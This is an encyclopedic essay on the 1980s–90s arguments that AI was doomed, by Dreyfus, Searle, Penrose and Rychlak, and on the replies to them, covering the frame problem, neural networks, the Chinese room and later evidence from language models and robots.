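# The 1990s argument that artificial intelligence was a doomed undertaking, and the replies to it

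## The computational view of thought around 1990 and the people who rejected it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence when people do it. From the field's beginnings in the 1950s, many of its researchers also believed that human thinking is a kind of computation, and that the right program would reproduce it and so explain it. Between 1980 and the mid-1990s, some philosophers, scientists and psychologists argued that this belief was false, that the machines would never work as hoped, or both.

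The dispute was mostly about four of these critics. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, held that nobody can write down everyday skill and common sense as rules. John Searle, also a philosopher at Berkeley, held that running a program is never enough to understand anything. Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician, held that conscious thinking does things no mechanical procedure can do. Joseph Rychlak, a clinical psychologist at Loyola University of Chicago, held that people reason by purposes and opposites, which a computer cannot do. In a 1992 defence of AI, Patrick Hayes, Kenneth Ford and Jack Adams-Webber named Searle, Penrose and Rychlak as writers who thought the field doomed. The word "doomed" covered several different charges, and we need a few terms to tell them apart.

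### Programs and levels of description

Penrose (1990), in a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, defines an algorithm as a step-by-step mechanical procedure for working towards an answer from any given input. A program is an algorithm written out for a computer. The text does nothing until a physical system, called an implementation, runs it.

Suppose a library's computer calculates fines for late books with the line "if days late is more than 0, fine = days late × 20". An engineer could describe what happens when this line runs as voltages rising and falling across thousands of transistors. In machine code, the elementary instructions that the processor executes, it is a short sequence that fetches the number in one memory cell, compares it with zero, multiplies it by twenty and stores the result in another cell. The programmer would describe it with the single line above, and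 the librarian would say that a borrower kept a novel five days too long and owes a hundred pence. All four descriptions are true. If the bill is wrong, the cause may be a burnt-out transistor, a bad translation into machine code, a mistyped line or a wrong date on the loan, and someone who looks only at the transistors will find only the first of these.

The same program can run on very different hardware. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, repeats an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which one machine uses 4 volts and 7 volts for the two binary digits, while in another a cat straining at its leash pulls open a gate to do the same job. The two machines are computationally equivalent. The program also doesn't determine what it is about. Nothing in the line about fines concerns books, and with new labels the same arithmetic would calculate parking charges. Searle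 built his case on the question of whether that gap matters for minds.

It is harder than it looks to say what makes a physical thing an implementation of a given program. Searle complained that practitioners had no agreed account of when two systems run the same program. Penrose asked whether a printed description of the steps might count as an implementation, and if not, why not. Both thought that people who compared minds to programs needed to answer such questions.

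### Computationalism

Computationalism is the view that thinking is, or is best explained as, the running of suitable programs. Searle opposed it but gave a fair account of its appeal, which starts from two results in mathematical logic. The first, the Church–Turing thesis, is that for any algorithm there is a Turing machine that can carry it out. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape according to a table of instructions. The second, which Alan Turing proved, is that a single universal machine can do the work of all the others. People do some of their thinking by algorithm. In long division, for example, a person follows the same steps as a machine, though only the person does so consciously. So perhaps much of the thinking people are unaware of, such as understanding a sentence or recognising what they see, also consists of algorithms running on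 the brain. If so, psychologists could discover these algorithms by writing programs and checking them against human performance.

The obvious worry is that a computer responds only to the form of its symbols, not to their meaning. Computationalists could reply that proof theory, a branch of logic, had shown that rules sensitive only to the form of sentences can, within known limits, track the relations between their meanings.

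The argument is weakest at the "perhaps". The mathematics establishes what a universal machine could do but leaves open whether the brain is one. That was a question for a research programme, and its supporters could reasonably ask for time to answer it.

Supporters of the computational view also differed in how much they claimed. Searle used "Strong AI" for the view that having a mind is just having a program, and "Cognitivism" for the more modest view that the brain is a digital computer, which allows that a mind may need something else as well. He thought a fairly large number of people held only the modest view.

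### Symbols, networks and expert systems

For most of this period AI meant symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules that people write. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, traces it to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had concluded by 1955 that strings of bits could stand for anything in the world and that programs could act as rules relating them. Newell and Simon later hypothesised that being a physical symbol system, their name for a device that stores symbols and manipulates them by rules, is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that anything intelligent would turn out, on analysis, to be such a system, and "sufficient" meant that any large enough system of this kind could be organised to show general intelligence.

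A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules that someone has written. It consists of many simple units, each with a numerical level of activity that it passes to other units along connections of varying strength. A designer supplies example inputs with the correct outputs, and a procedure adjusts the connection strengths, which store what the network learns. By 1956 Frank Rosenblatt had such a network, the perceptron, sorting simple patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer could not in practice compute certain functions, such as whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even. Their theorems did not apply to networks with more layers, but most of the field considered the matter closed. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe the research as reduced by 1970 to a few lonely, underfunded efforts. It revived in the 1980s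 under the name of connectionism.

Researchers usually ran neural networks as simulations on ordinary digital computers, so the networks were a form of computation even though they rivalled symbolic AI. An argument against computation would therefore apply to them, even if an argument against rules might not.

Expert systems were the commercial success of the symbolic approach. An expert system gives advice from rules that its builders obtain from human specialists, typically a few hundred or a few thousand statements such as "if the engine turns over but does not start, check the fuel". In the preface to *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal *Daedalus*, the editor reported substantial agreement that expert systems were a technological breakthrough, but controversy over whether they had contributed anything to science.

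### Two aims

That split verdict was possible because AI had two aims, to build useful machines and to explain the mind. Gaines and Shaw, in *Personal Construct Psychology and the Cognitive Revolution*, assign these aims to separate disciplines: artificial intelligence wrote programs to emulate human behaviour, and cognitive science used computer models to account for it. Psychologists liked programs because they could inspect every step of one, which they could not do with a person. But Gaines and Shaw also point out that a program may match a person's behaviour exactly without resembling the person in any other way. Penrose had an example in Deep Thought, a chess computer that had beaten grandmasters in some games. It relied much more than they did on deep calculation and much less on judgement, so its success at chess did little to explain how grandmasters think.

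Some defenders of AI cared little about making machines humanlike. In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Hayes argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that passing it is not a sensible goal for the field, so a proof that no computer would ever pass would not count against AI as he conceived it.

### What "doomed" could mean

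The mildest charge against AI was that the field had stalled, and people disagreed about this less than the tone of the debate suggests. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme. He took the term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who used it for an enterprise that does very well in a limited domain, then meets important phenomena its methods can't handle, and loses its followers once a better approach appears. Minsky had once predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation", but in 1982 he called it one of the hardest that science had ever undertaken. Dreyfus could even quote Douglas Lenat, the most ambitious builder of symbolic systems at the time, who wrote in 1991 that most current AI research was stalled. But Lenat was halfway through a ten-year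 project to write down what everybody knows, and gave it a 60 percent chance of success. A stall is no evidence that AI is impossible, so people could agree that the field had stalled and still disagree about whether it could succeed.

Dreyfus went further and said there was no reason to think that symbolic AI could ever succeed. He acknowledged that nobody had proved it impossible, and he left open whether neural networks could be intelligent. Terry Winograd had written one of the most admired symbolic programs, SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks in response to typed English commands. He later came to a similar view, which he and Fernando Flores argued for in a 1986 book. People went on pairing his name with Dreyfus's. Dunlop (2000), in *Mind Versus Computer*, reviewed a collection whose subtitle asked whether the two had been right. In *Embedded or embodied?*, the sociologist Harry Collins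 (1996) accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three essential faults in his position.

Penrose made the much wider claim that no computation, whether it used rules or networks, could properly simulate even the outward signs of consciousness. On this view a computer must sooner or later behave differently from a person. Penrose did not always put it so strongly. In *Between The Motion And The Act*, Maudlin (1995) collected passages from Penrose's second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind*, and found both a prediction that long enough questioning would expose a robot's lack of consciousness and an admission that a computer might by chance produce the right output. Maudlin thought Penrose might in places mean only that no computer can simulate the physical workings of the brain, which is a narrower thesis, though most of the passages Maudlin quotes are about behaviour.

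Searle accepted that a computer could behave as if it had a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), the computer's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but it understands nothing. Ten years later he thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market, but he denied that the simulation would have a mind. The neurobiologist Gerald Edelman agreed with him, and relied heavily on computer models in his own research on the brain. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who worked in AI himself, likewise expected robots to behave more and more like people without ever becoming persons.

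Rychlak's position is closest to Searle's, because he objected to the process inside the machine, which in his view only passed on and combined what it received. But he also ran memory experiments on people to support his account of human reasoning, so part of his case, unlike Searle's, could be tested.

Searle (1995) wrote in *The Mystery of Consciousness* that he and Edelman accepted what he called Weak AI, and that Penrose rejected even that. The meaning of the label had changed slightly by then. In 1980 Weak AI meant that the computer is a powerful tool for framing and testing hypotheses about the mind; by 1990 it meant that a computer can simulate the processes of the brain and the mind. Penrose rejected the later thesis, but his argument does not rule out psychologists using computers as tools.

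These differences determine what would count as a refutation of each critic. A rule-based program with ordinary common sense would have refuted Dreyfus, though he would have been rather pleased by a neural network that had it. A computer that talked just as people do, however much it was questioned, would have counted heavily against Penrose, who regarded passing the Turing test as fairly strong evidence of consciousness. It would not have counted against Searle, because he disputed whether the test was adequate.

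Searle and Penrose objected to the idea that computers could have minds, but neither thought that only living creatures could. Searle wrote that a machine could think if it had causal powers equal to those of the brain. Penrose accepted that an artefact could be intelligent if it used some physical process beyond computation, though he added that nobody had the understanding to build one, even in principle.

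### The dispute from 1980 to 1996

The critics were writing about a field whose fortunes changed quickly. Companies bought expert systems eagerly in the first half of the 1980s. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, and investment fell. Interest in neural networks revived in the same years, faster than insiders expected. Papert wrote in Daedalus that late in 1985 he would not have believed that connectionism was about to become the central talking point of AI.

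- 1980: Searle publishes *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, with the distinction between strong and weak AI and the thought experiment that became known as the Chinese room.
- 1986: David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues publish *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the main text of the neural-network revival. Dreyfus reports 6,000 back orders on the day it went on sale.
- 1988: The *Daedalus* issue appears, with critics and AI researchers side by side.
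- 1989: Penrose publishes *The Emperor's New Mind*.
- 1990: Searle restates the Chinese room for general readers in the January issue of Scientific American (1990). In March he tells the American Philosophical Association that computation is not a physical feature of anything, but depends on an observer's interpretation. In December *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* prints Penrose's summary of his book; *Has Penrose Disproved A.I.?* counts 37 reviews in the same issue.
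- 1991: Rychlak publishes *Artificial Intelligence and Human Reason*.
- 1992: Dreyfus reissues his book of 1972 with a new introduction, in which he treats symbolic AI as a bygone period of history. Hayes, Ford and Adams-Webber publish their reply to the critics.
- 1994: Penrose publishes *Shadows of the Mind*.
- 1995: Maudlin and other specialists review Penrose's new book, and Searle surveys the rival theories of consciousness in the *New York Review of Books*. Hayes and Ford announce the first Simon Newcomb Awards, mock prizes for silly arguments against AI.
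- 1996: Penrose answers his reviewers in January, the month in which Collins's review of Dreyfus appears in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Ford and Hayes (1996), in *The 1996 Simon Newcomb Award*, remark that their subject may be unique in how often and how virulently people attack it.

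## Dreyfus: skill and common sense cannot be written down as rules

Of the four critics, Dreyfus began earliest, and his claim is the easiest to test.

### The report of 1965

Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at MIT when his students told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete (Brey 2001). He discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist, and wrote a report that the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, released despite objections from Newell and Simon.

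In 1957, Simon forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared these forecasts with the record. A ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. Government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, which he called the field's most unequivocal failure. He saw the same pattern everywhere, with early success followed by stagnation.

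Dreyfus's explanation was that programs had only poor substitutes for some human abilities. A chess player is dimly aware of the whole board and notices where the trouble lies, while a program has to search through moves. People see what is essential to a problem, while a program uses trial and error. People also tolerate ambiguity that a program must remove by listing the possibilities. Dreyfus concluded that some kinds of intelligent activity would require an entirely different sort of computer, and that the brain was the only existing example.

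### Common sense as know-how

By 1992 Dreyfus had a better account of what was missing. In a 1998 lecture at the University of Houston, he illustrated it with a story that the AI researcher Eugene Charniak had used in trying to make a program understand what a four-year-old understands. Two girls are shopping for Jack's birthday. One decides on a kite, and the other objects that Jack has a kite and will make her take it back. A child knows at once that "it" means the new kite. A program working from facts needs rules stating that people bring presents to birthdays, that shops take things back, and that someone who has a kite rarely wants another. These rules have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions too, since a boy who has a marble usually does want another, unless he already has a drawerful.

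Lenat thought the remedy was more knowledge. His project, Cyc, was to hold at least ten thousand times as much as a typical expert system, including the fact that when the president is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. Dreyfus answered that most of what people know about everyday life is know-how, like the ability to ride a bicycle, rather than a collection of facts. Trying to turn it all into statements seemed hopeless to him.

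Dreyfus took his main argument from Stuart's description of how people acquire a skill. A beginner at chess follows rules about features that anyone can pick out, such as the value of the pieces. With some experience, the player also notices features that depend on the position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A competent player sets goals and looks for whatever serves them. A proficient player immediately sees what the position is about but may still have to work out the move. A grandmaster immediately sees the move too, and uses the remaining time to check it. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the grandmaster was still following the beginner's rules unconsciously. He compared this to supposing that a cyclist who learned with training wheels still rides on invisible ones.

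On this account, everyone is as expert at ordinary life as a grandmaster is at chess. People entering a familiar kind of room ignore the dust unless they are janitors, and the windows unless the room is hot. They do this without consulting a description of rooms. In a seventeenth-century nobleman's drawing room, they would have to rely on such a description, and they would not know where to look or how to behave.

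### The regress of rules

Dreyfus illustrated the difficulty of writing down know-how as rules with an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, who had studied a society in which gifts matter a great deal. A person who receives a gift there must give something in return, but it has to come later and be different, because handing back the same thing at once amounts to a refusal. A program that stored this as a rule would still have to determine how much later and how different. A second rule might allow close friends a shorter delay, but then the program must decide whether a colleague from the next office is a close friend. Each new rule contains words that somebody has to apply, and if applying them always takes another rule, the series never ends unless, as people do, one relies on a trained sense of what suits the occasion.

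In 1965 Dreyfus listed an infinite regress among the threats to AI. In 1992 he raised it against Lenat, who expected to keep Cyc from slowing down by adding "meta-knowledge" (knowledge about which knowledge to use). Dreyfus replied that meta-rules were "just more meaningless facts" and might well make matters worse.

The regress does not prove that computers cannot follow rules. A processor's circuits execute its elementary instructions without needing a further rule, so the regress stops there, just as it does in a person. Dreyfus needed the additional premise that the simple, fixed features a machine can detect without interpretation never add up to the things people respond to, such as an insult or a close friend. That premise may be true, but it is a prediction about what researchers will manage to build.

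### The frame problem

AI researchers had already found a related difficulty. In 1969 John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, and Patrick Hayes, who later helped write the 1992 defence of AI, described what they called the frame problem, which is how a reasoner can know what an action leaves unchanged. They wanted a program to plan by logical deduction, in a notation where each action leads from one situation to the next. Such a program can conclude only what follows from its axioms. If no axiom covers the light, a program that has just opened a door cannot conclude that the light is still on.

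Take a household robot with four actions and five facts to keep track of.

| Action | Door open | Light on | Kettle full | Cup on table | Radio on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | changes | same | same | same | same |
| Switch on the light | same | changes | same | same | same |
| Fill the kettle | same | same | changes | same | same |
| Put the cup on the shelf | same | same | same | changes | same |

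Each of the table's 20 cells needs an axiom. Four are effect axioms, which state what an action changes, for instance that the door is open after the robot opens it. The other 16 are frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged. One of them is that the light is on after the robot opens the door if and only if it was on before, or in symbols on(light, result(open-door, s)) ↔ on(light, s), where s is the earlier situation. With A actions and F facts, where each action changes k facts, the programmer has to write A × k effect axioms and A × (F − k) frame axioms. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts, where each action changes five facts, needs 500 effect axioms and 99,500 frame axioms.

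The natural solution is a single default rule that whatever an action is not known to change stays as it was. The small robot then needs five axioms instead of 20. Ordinary logic cannot express such a default, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Here, learning that the door is wired to the light should cancel one. So researchers developed nonmonotonic logics, in which conclusions can be withdrawn. *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Sandewall, 2006) traces how the idea emerged in AI. But in 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that the obvious default gives the wrong answer for a man who loads a gun, waits and shoots. It allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait just as readily as it allows the victim to die. In 1991 Raymond Reiter found a way to use ordinary logic with one axiom for each fact, listing every action that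 can affect it. The larger robot would then need 1,000 axioms instead of 100,000.

That largely settles the bookkeeping, if somebody can list what each action affects. In a real house, opening a door may let the cat out or wake the baby. It may also change the air pressure in the hall by an amount that doesn't matter. A reasoner has to consider the cat and ignore the pressure, preferably without examining both first. The Dreyfus brothers gave their view in the title of a 1987 essay, *How to Stop Worrying about the Frame Problem Even Though It's Computationally Insoluble*. They thought people escape the problem because they don't work from a stock of neutral facts. Kenneth Ford, Hayes's co-author in 1992, looked for an answer in George Kelly's psychology of personal constructs.

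Dreyfus pointed out that symbolic programs took longer to find the relevant facts as they were given more of them, whereas people think of the right thing more easily as they learn more about a subject. Lenat acknowledged the slowdown and proposed to deal with it later.

### Relevance, the body and the situation

Dreyfus illustrated the problem of relevance with a story about a baseball manager who consults a computer and sends in a substitute batter, who wins the game. The owner protests that the substitute had the lower batting average. The manager replies that he had the higher average in day games, the owner answers that he did badly against left-handed pitchers, and the argument could continue indefinitely. The computer can supply all these facts. But knowing which ones matter requires recognizing what kind of situation it is, and recognizing the situation requires having already picked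 out what matters. Dreyfus called this the circularity of relevance and thought that only experience broke the circle.

Dreyfus also thought that the experience had to belong to a creature with a body. Lenat had used the example of Mary, who sees a dog in the window. If she wants "it", the word means the dog, but if she smashes "it" or presses her nose up against "it", the word means the window. Dreyfus suggested that readers work this out by imagining themselves in front of the glass. He also noted that Lenat's list of the basic ideas to which all metaphors supposedly reduce included up, back, pain, cold and inside, which people learn by having a body.

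A television programme had presented Dreyfus with a counterexample: Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, moved about in the world and was an expert at dealing with people, so she was nothing like a database. His reply is fair, but it weakens his thesis considerably. If so little bodily experience is enough, the body seems to be one of several sources of common sense.

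Some AI researchers agreed with much of this. Philip Agre and David Chapman at MIT wrote programs that played computer games without an internal model of the world, by responding to things such as "the cup I am drinking from". Dreyfus admired the work but said the programmers had still decided in advance which features could be relevant. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued that such programs were symbolic systems after all.

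### The replies

Seymour Papert, at MIT, answered Dreyfus's early papers in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He said he objected to Dreyfus's reasoning, not his conclusions. He argued that how it feels to play chess does not show how a machine must play it, and hardly shows even how the brain does. A person looking at a blue sky, for example, sees no trace of the separate cells in the retina. He also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as the failure of all. Dreyfus had written as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by going through it from the top, but if the list is sorted, a program can keep halving it and find one entry among a million in about 20 comparisons.

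Papert denied that AI was stagnating. He argued that it was becoming specialised, as aviation had when people who built and flew whole aeroplanes gave way to specialists who did neither, and that an outsider might mistake this change for a standstill. He also reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press. His best point was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the feeble machines of the first decade, and never asked what one with a million times the capacity might do.

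When the book's first edition came out, the philosopher Bernard Williams objected in The New York Review of Books that old failed predictions prove little. Dreyfus agreed in a letter to the journal that a list of failures does not show that intelligent machines are impossible.

McCarthy's reply was more patient than Papert's and conceded more. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, called the brothers' history of the field approximately correct and agreed that the problem of common sense was unsolved. But he argued that science is slow and that a problem that has lasted 30 years may still be soluble. He had proposed the research only in 1958, and formal nonmonotonic reasoning had not arrived until the late 1970s. He allowed that AI might need processes other than logical inference. He also rejected the appeal to experience, arguing that people observe very little of what their brains do,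 so their failure to notice any steps in recognising a likeness is no evidence that there are none. He added that the brothers had not described their own "similarity-recognition ability". In a companion note, *The rationalist approach to AI* (1986), he accepted that some of the phenomena they mentioned were real problems that AI systems must solve.

He thought that one of them, "ambiguity tolerance", had already proved useful. Dreyfus had never explained it very clearly, but nonmonotonic logic made some forms of it definable. A program can assume by default that a term has one meaning, and drop that assumption only when it meets a case that fits one possible meaning but not another.

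Dreyfus answered the point about unconscious steps by challenging the evidence for Newell and Simon's hypothesis. They had admitted that the main evidence was the absence of any specific competitor, which he called the "what else could it be" defence. Once neural networks offered an alternative, he said, skilled people's experience of their own skill deserved to be trusted until psychology or neuroscience gave reason to doubt it. This shifts the burden of proof but does not settle whether McCarthy's unseen steps exist.

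In 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed five reviews of the 1992 edition and a response by Dreyfus. The reviewers included McCarthy and John Haugeland, who had nicknamed symbolic AI "Good Old-Fashioned AI" and whose review was titled *Body and world* (1996). Collins criticised Dreyfus for, among other things, drawing a false division between formal and informal knowledge. The words "embedded" and "embodied" in Collins's title refer to the question of whether a mind depends more on a society or on a body. Madeleine's case favours society, since she had limited use of her body but a great deal of conversation.

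Strom and Darden (1996), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?*, addressed Dreyfus's charge that symbolic AI was a degenerating research programme, a term he borrowed from Lakatos. Dreyfus had plenty of evidence. Japan had just closed its ten-year Fifth Generation project, which was to have produced intelligent machines, and the US Defense Department had spent five years and 500 million dollars on three goals without coming close to any. But Lakatos held that a degenerating programme can recover, and that scientists may reasonably stay with one. The charge was therefore a good reason to put new money elsewhere, but it gave little support to Dreyfus's claim that symbolic AI would never succeed.

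### What Dreyfus expected of neural networks

Dreyfus welcomed the networks because they seemed to perform tasks without a theory of them. His best evidence was NETtalk, which learned to read English text aloud. It took in seven characters at a time, and its trainers supplied the correct pronunciation of the middle one. Its output was noise at first but became intelligible with training. If the network had discovered a theory of English pronunciation, one would expect copies trained from different random connections to develop the same internal features. Researchers looked for such features and found none that were consistent across copies.

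But Dreyfus was nearly as pessimistic about the prospects of neural networks as about Cyc's. A network has to generalise from its training examples to new cases, and many different generalisations fit the same examples. He told the story of an army network that seemed to have learned to tell photographs of forests with tanks from photographs without them. Someone then noticed that the tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The story may well be a legend, but networks do pick up accidental cues of this kind. Dreyfus said that designers could rule out unwanted generalisations in advance, but the intelligence would then be theirs, just as it would belong to whoever chose the training examples.

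Dreyfus thought reinforcement learning more promising. In this method a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward, so it needs no teacher who knows the right answers. One such program had played hundreds of thousands of games of backgammon against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. But somebody has to write the rule that gives the reward, which is easy for backgammon but which nobody has done for ordinary human life. People have needs and feelings, and do without such a rule. Dreyfus wrote that connectionism was probably "getting its deserved chance to fail". He thought building a learning device sufficiently like people was at least as unlikely to succeed as writing down their common sense.

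### Machines that learned common sense and skill

It succeeded. Large language models are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text, and they easily answer questions about Jack's kite and Mary's window, though nobody gave them the rules. This bears out Dreyfus's criticism of Lenat, whose Cyc found some commercial uses but never could teach itself by reading. It also refutes Dreyfus's forecast about networks. Schuering and Schmid, who revisited Dreyfus's claims in 2024, judge that recent advances have exceeded even optimistic forecasts, with human-level results in processing text and images. They list factual and logical mistakes among the remaining problems, and ask whether adding symbolic methods would fix them.

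Papert's question about size therefore turned out to be the right one, since much of the difference between NETtalk and a language model is scale. Dreyfus's claim about the body has held up less well. A language model has never stood in front of a shop window. A defender of Dreyfus could say that it learned from people who had and depends on their experience, but that would still mean a machine can acquire a good deal of common sense at second hand, which Dreyfus denied.

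Models had more trouble judging relevance. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of those picked on the last day are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percent across the models tested. Those models were from 2024, and much stronger ones have followed, but the mistake is the one Dreyfus described, in which the model has a fact but misjudges whether it matters.

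Learning has also produced physical skills that Dreyfus doubted it could. In 1967 he argued that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, a problem Papert considered routine engineering. David D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, pitted a robot against 29 people. It beat all the beginners and just over half of the intermediate players, and lost to all the advanced ones. Housework is closer to what Dreyfus meant by everyday coping, because no two kitchens are alike. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. The robot ran a model called π0.5, which had learned partly from people steering robots by remote control and partly from pictures and text on the web. Dreyfus would have said that the people who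 chose and performed the examples supplied the intelligence, but an apprentice also learns from other people's examples, and nobody denies that the resulting skill is the apprentice's own.

Dreyfus's view that skill involves no theory has become harder to defend, at least for chess, his favourite case. He wrote in 1992 that if a chess network detected the features that masters think about, it would have discovered the theory of chess that symbolic researchers had long sought. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a network that had learned chess by playing itself, and detected many such concepts in its internal activity. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from the same system that were new to human players. Four leading grandmasters studied examples of these concepts and then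 solved more of the related chess puzzles than before. This falls short of the full theory Dreyfus had in mind, because a concept that researchers detect in a network may play no part in choosing its moves. But some of what the network learned by practice was definite enough for people to isolate and teach to others.

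## Searle: a program has no meaning of its own

Dreyfus's case rested on what programs failed to do, so a better program could refute it. Searle instead assumed that the program worked perfectly and asked whether anything in the machine understood what it was doing. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a man runs a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of the language. In 1990 Searle argued that something counts as running a program only to somebody who interprets it that way, and that on the usual definition even a wall runs one.

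### The Chinese room

Searle's example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Anyone who hears this will say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the program understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories.

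Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to match the Chinese symbols he is given with others to hand back, going only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the symbols he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good to them, but he knows that the English stories are about hamburgers and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

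Searle has done everything the computer does, so if he doesn't understand Chinese by doing it, neither does the computer. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and rated his French below his English and his German below his French. But he put the computer's understanding at zero, along with that of his car and his adding machine.

The room supports a general argument, which Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out in steps:

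1. Programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape, which Searle calls syntax.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about that election, and Searle calls this semantics. (Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality.)
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

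Searle added the premise that brains cause minds and concluded that a thinking machine must match the brain's causal powers, which a program can't supply by itself. He compared this to saying that an electric engine must be at least as powerful as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, which leaves open how the electric engine works.

Searle meant the argument to cover neural networks too. He replaced the room with a gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of one unit in a network. None of them knows any Chinese, and in his view the gym as a whole can't learn any either. He added that one man working step by step could carry out any computation the gym could.

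Searle denied only that the right program guarantees thinking, so his conclusion does not rule out computers that think. He admitted that it is logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness, just as it gives off heat and a humming noise. He regarded this as scientifically out of the question, but he did not intend the Chinese room to refute it.

### Systems, robots and water pipes

Searle had tried the example on AI researchers before he published it, and they disagreed about what was wrong with it. The favourite answer at Berkeley was the systems reply, which is that the man is only one part of a system, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand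 Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system wouldn't understand it either.

This answer needs more support than Searle gave it, because a part can have an ability that the whole lacks. A football team doesn't speak Chinese just because its goalkeeper does. Searle considered the suggestion that one subsystem in the man understands English and another Chinese. He replied that the only reason to believe in the Chinese subsystem is that the man gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough to show understanding was the point in dispute. He added that his stomach also takes something in, processes it and puts something out, so by this reasoning it might count as understanding too.

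Researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer into a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to things. Searle replied that this already conceded that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs. He doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. Others suggested a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (a junction between nerve cells). The man turns the right valves and the answer comes out at the far end, but neither he nor the pipes understand it.

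Searle argued that his opponents confused simulating a process with producing it. A program that simulates digestion, for example, won't digest a pizza. But this comparison assumes that thinking is like digestion. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator produces real sums, and supporters of strong AI hold that thinking is more like adding.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle in the same issue of Scientific American. They imagined someone who waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light doesn't consist of electromagnetic waves. The observation is correct but the conclusion is wrong, and they thought the Chinese room might mislead people in the same way. Searle replied that if the Churchlands meant symbols in the abstract, these have no physical powers and so are unlike electromagnetic waves. If they meant the physics of a particular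 computer, that does have physical powers, but strong AI treats the hardware as irrelevant.

### A second mind in the same head

*Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), an email exchange published in *Minds and Machines*, contains the most careful discussion of the systems reply. Donald Perlis, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, opened the exchange by considering the man who has memorised the program. He compared the man to a computer in which machine code runs a program written in a higher-level language. In this comparison, Searle's brain produces Searle's mind, which produces another mind at a higher level by working through the rules. Computer scientists call such a level virtual, meaning that it exists through the activity of the level below.

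On this view, one would expect Searle not to understand Chinese, because he is doing the work of the nerve cells. Perlis imagined a person who follows rules about dots on a screen and commands to small motors. The rules might amount to brilliant chess, although the person doesn't know any game is going on. Perlis named the second mind Virtual Jah-Sur. When Searle laboriously moved his mouth as the rules required, he would notice only odd noises, while Jah-Sur would know they were Mandarin.

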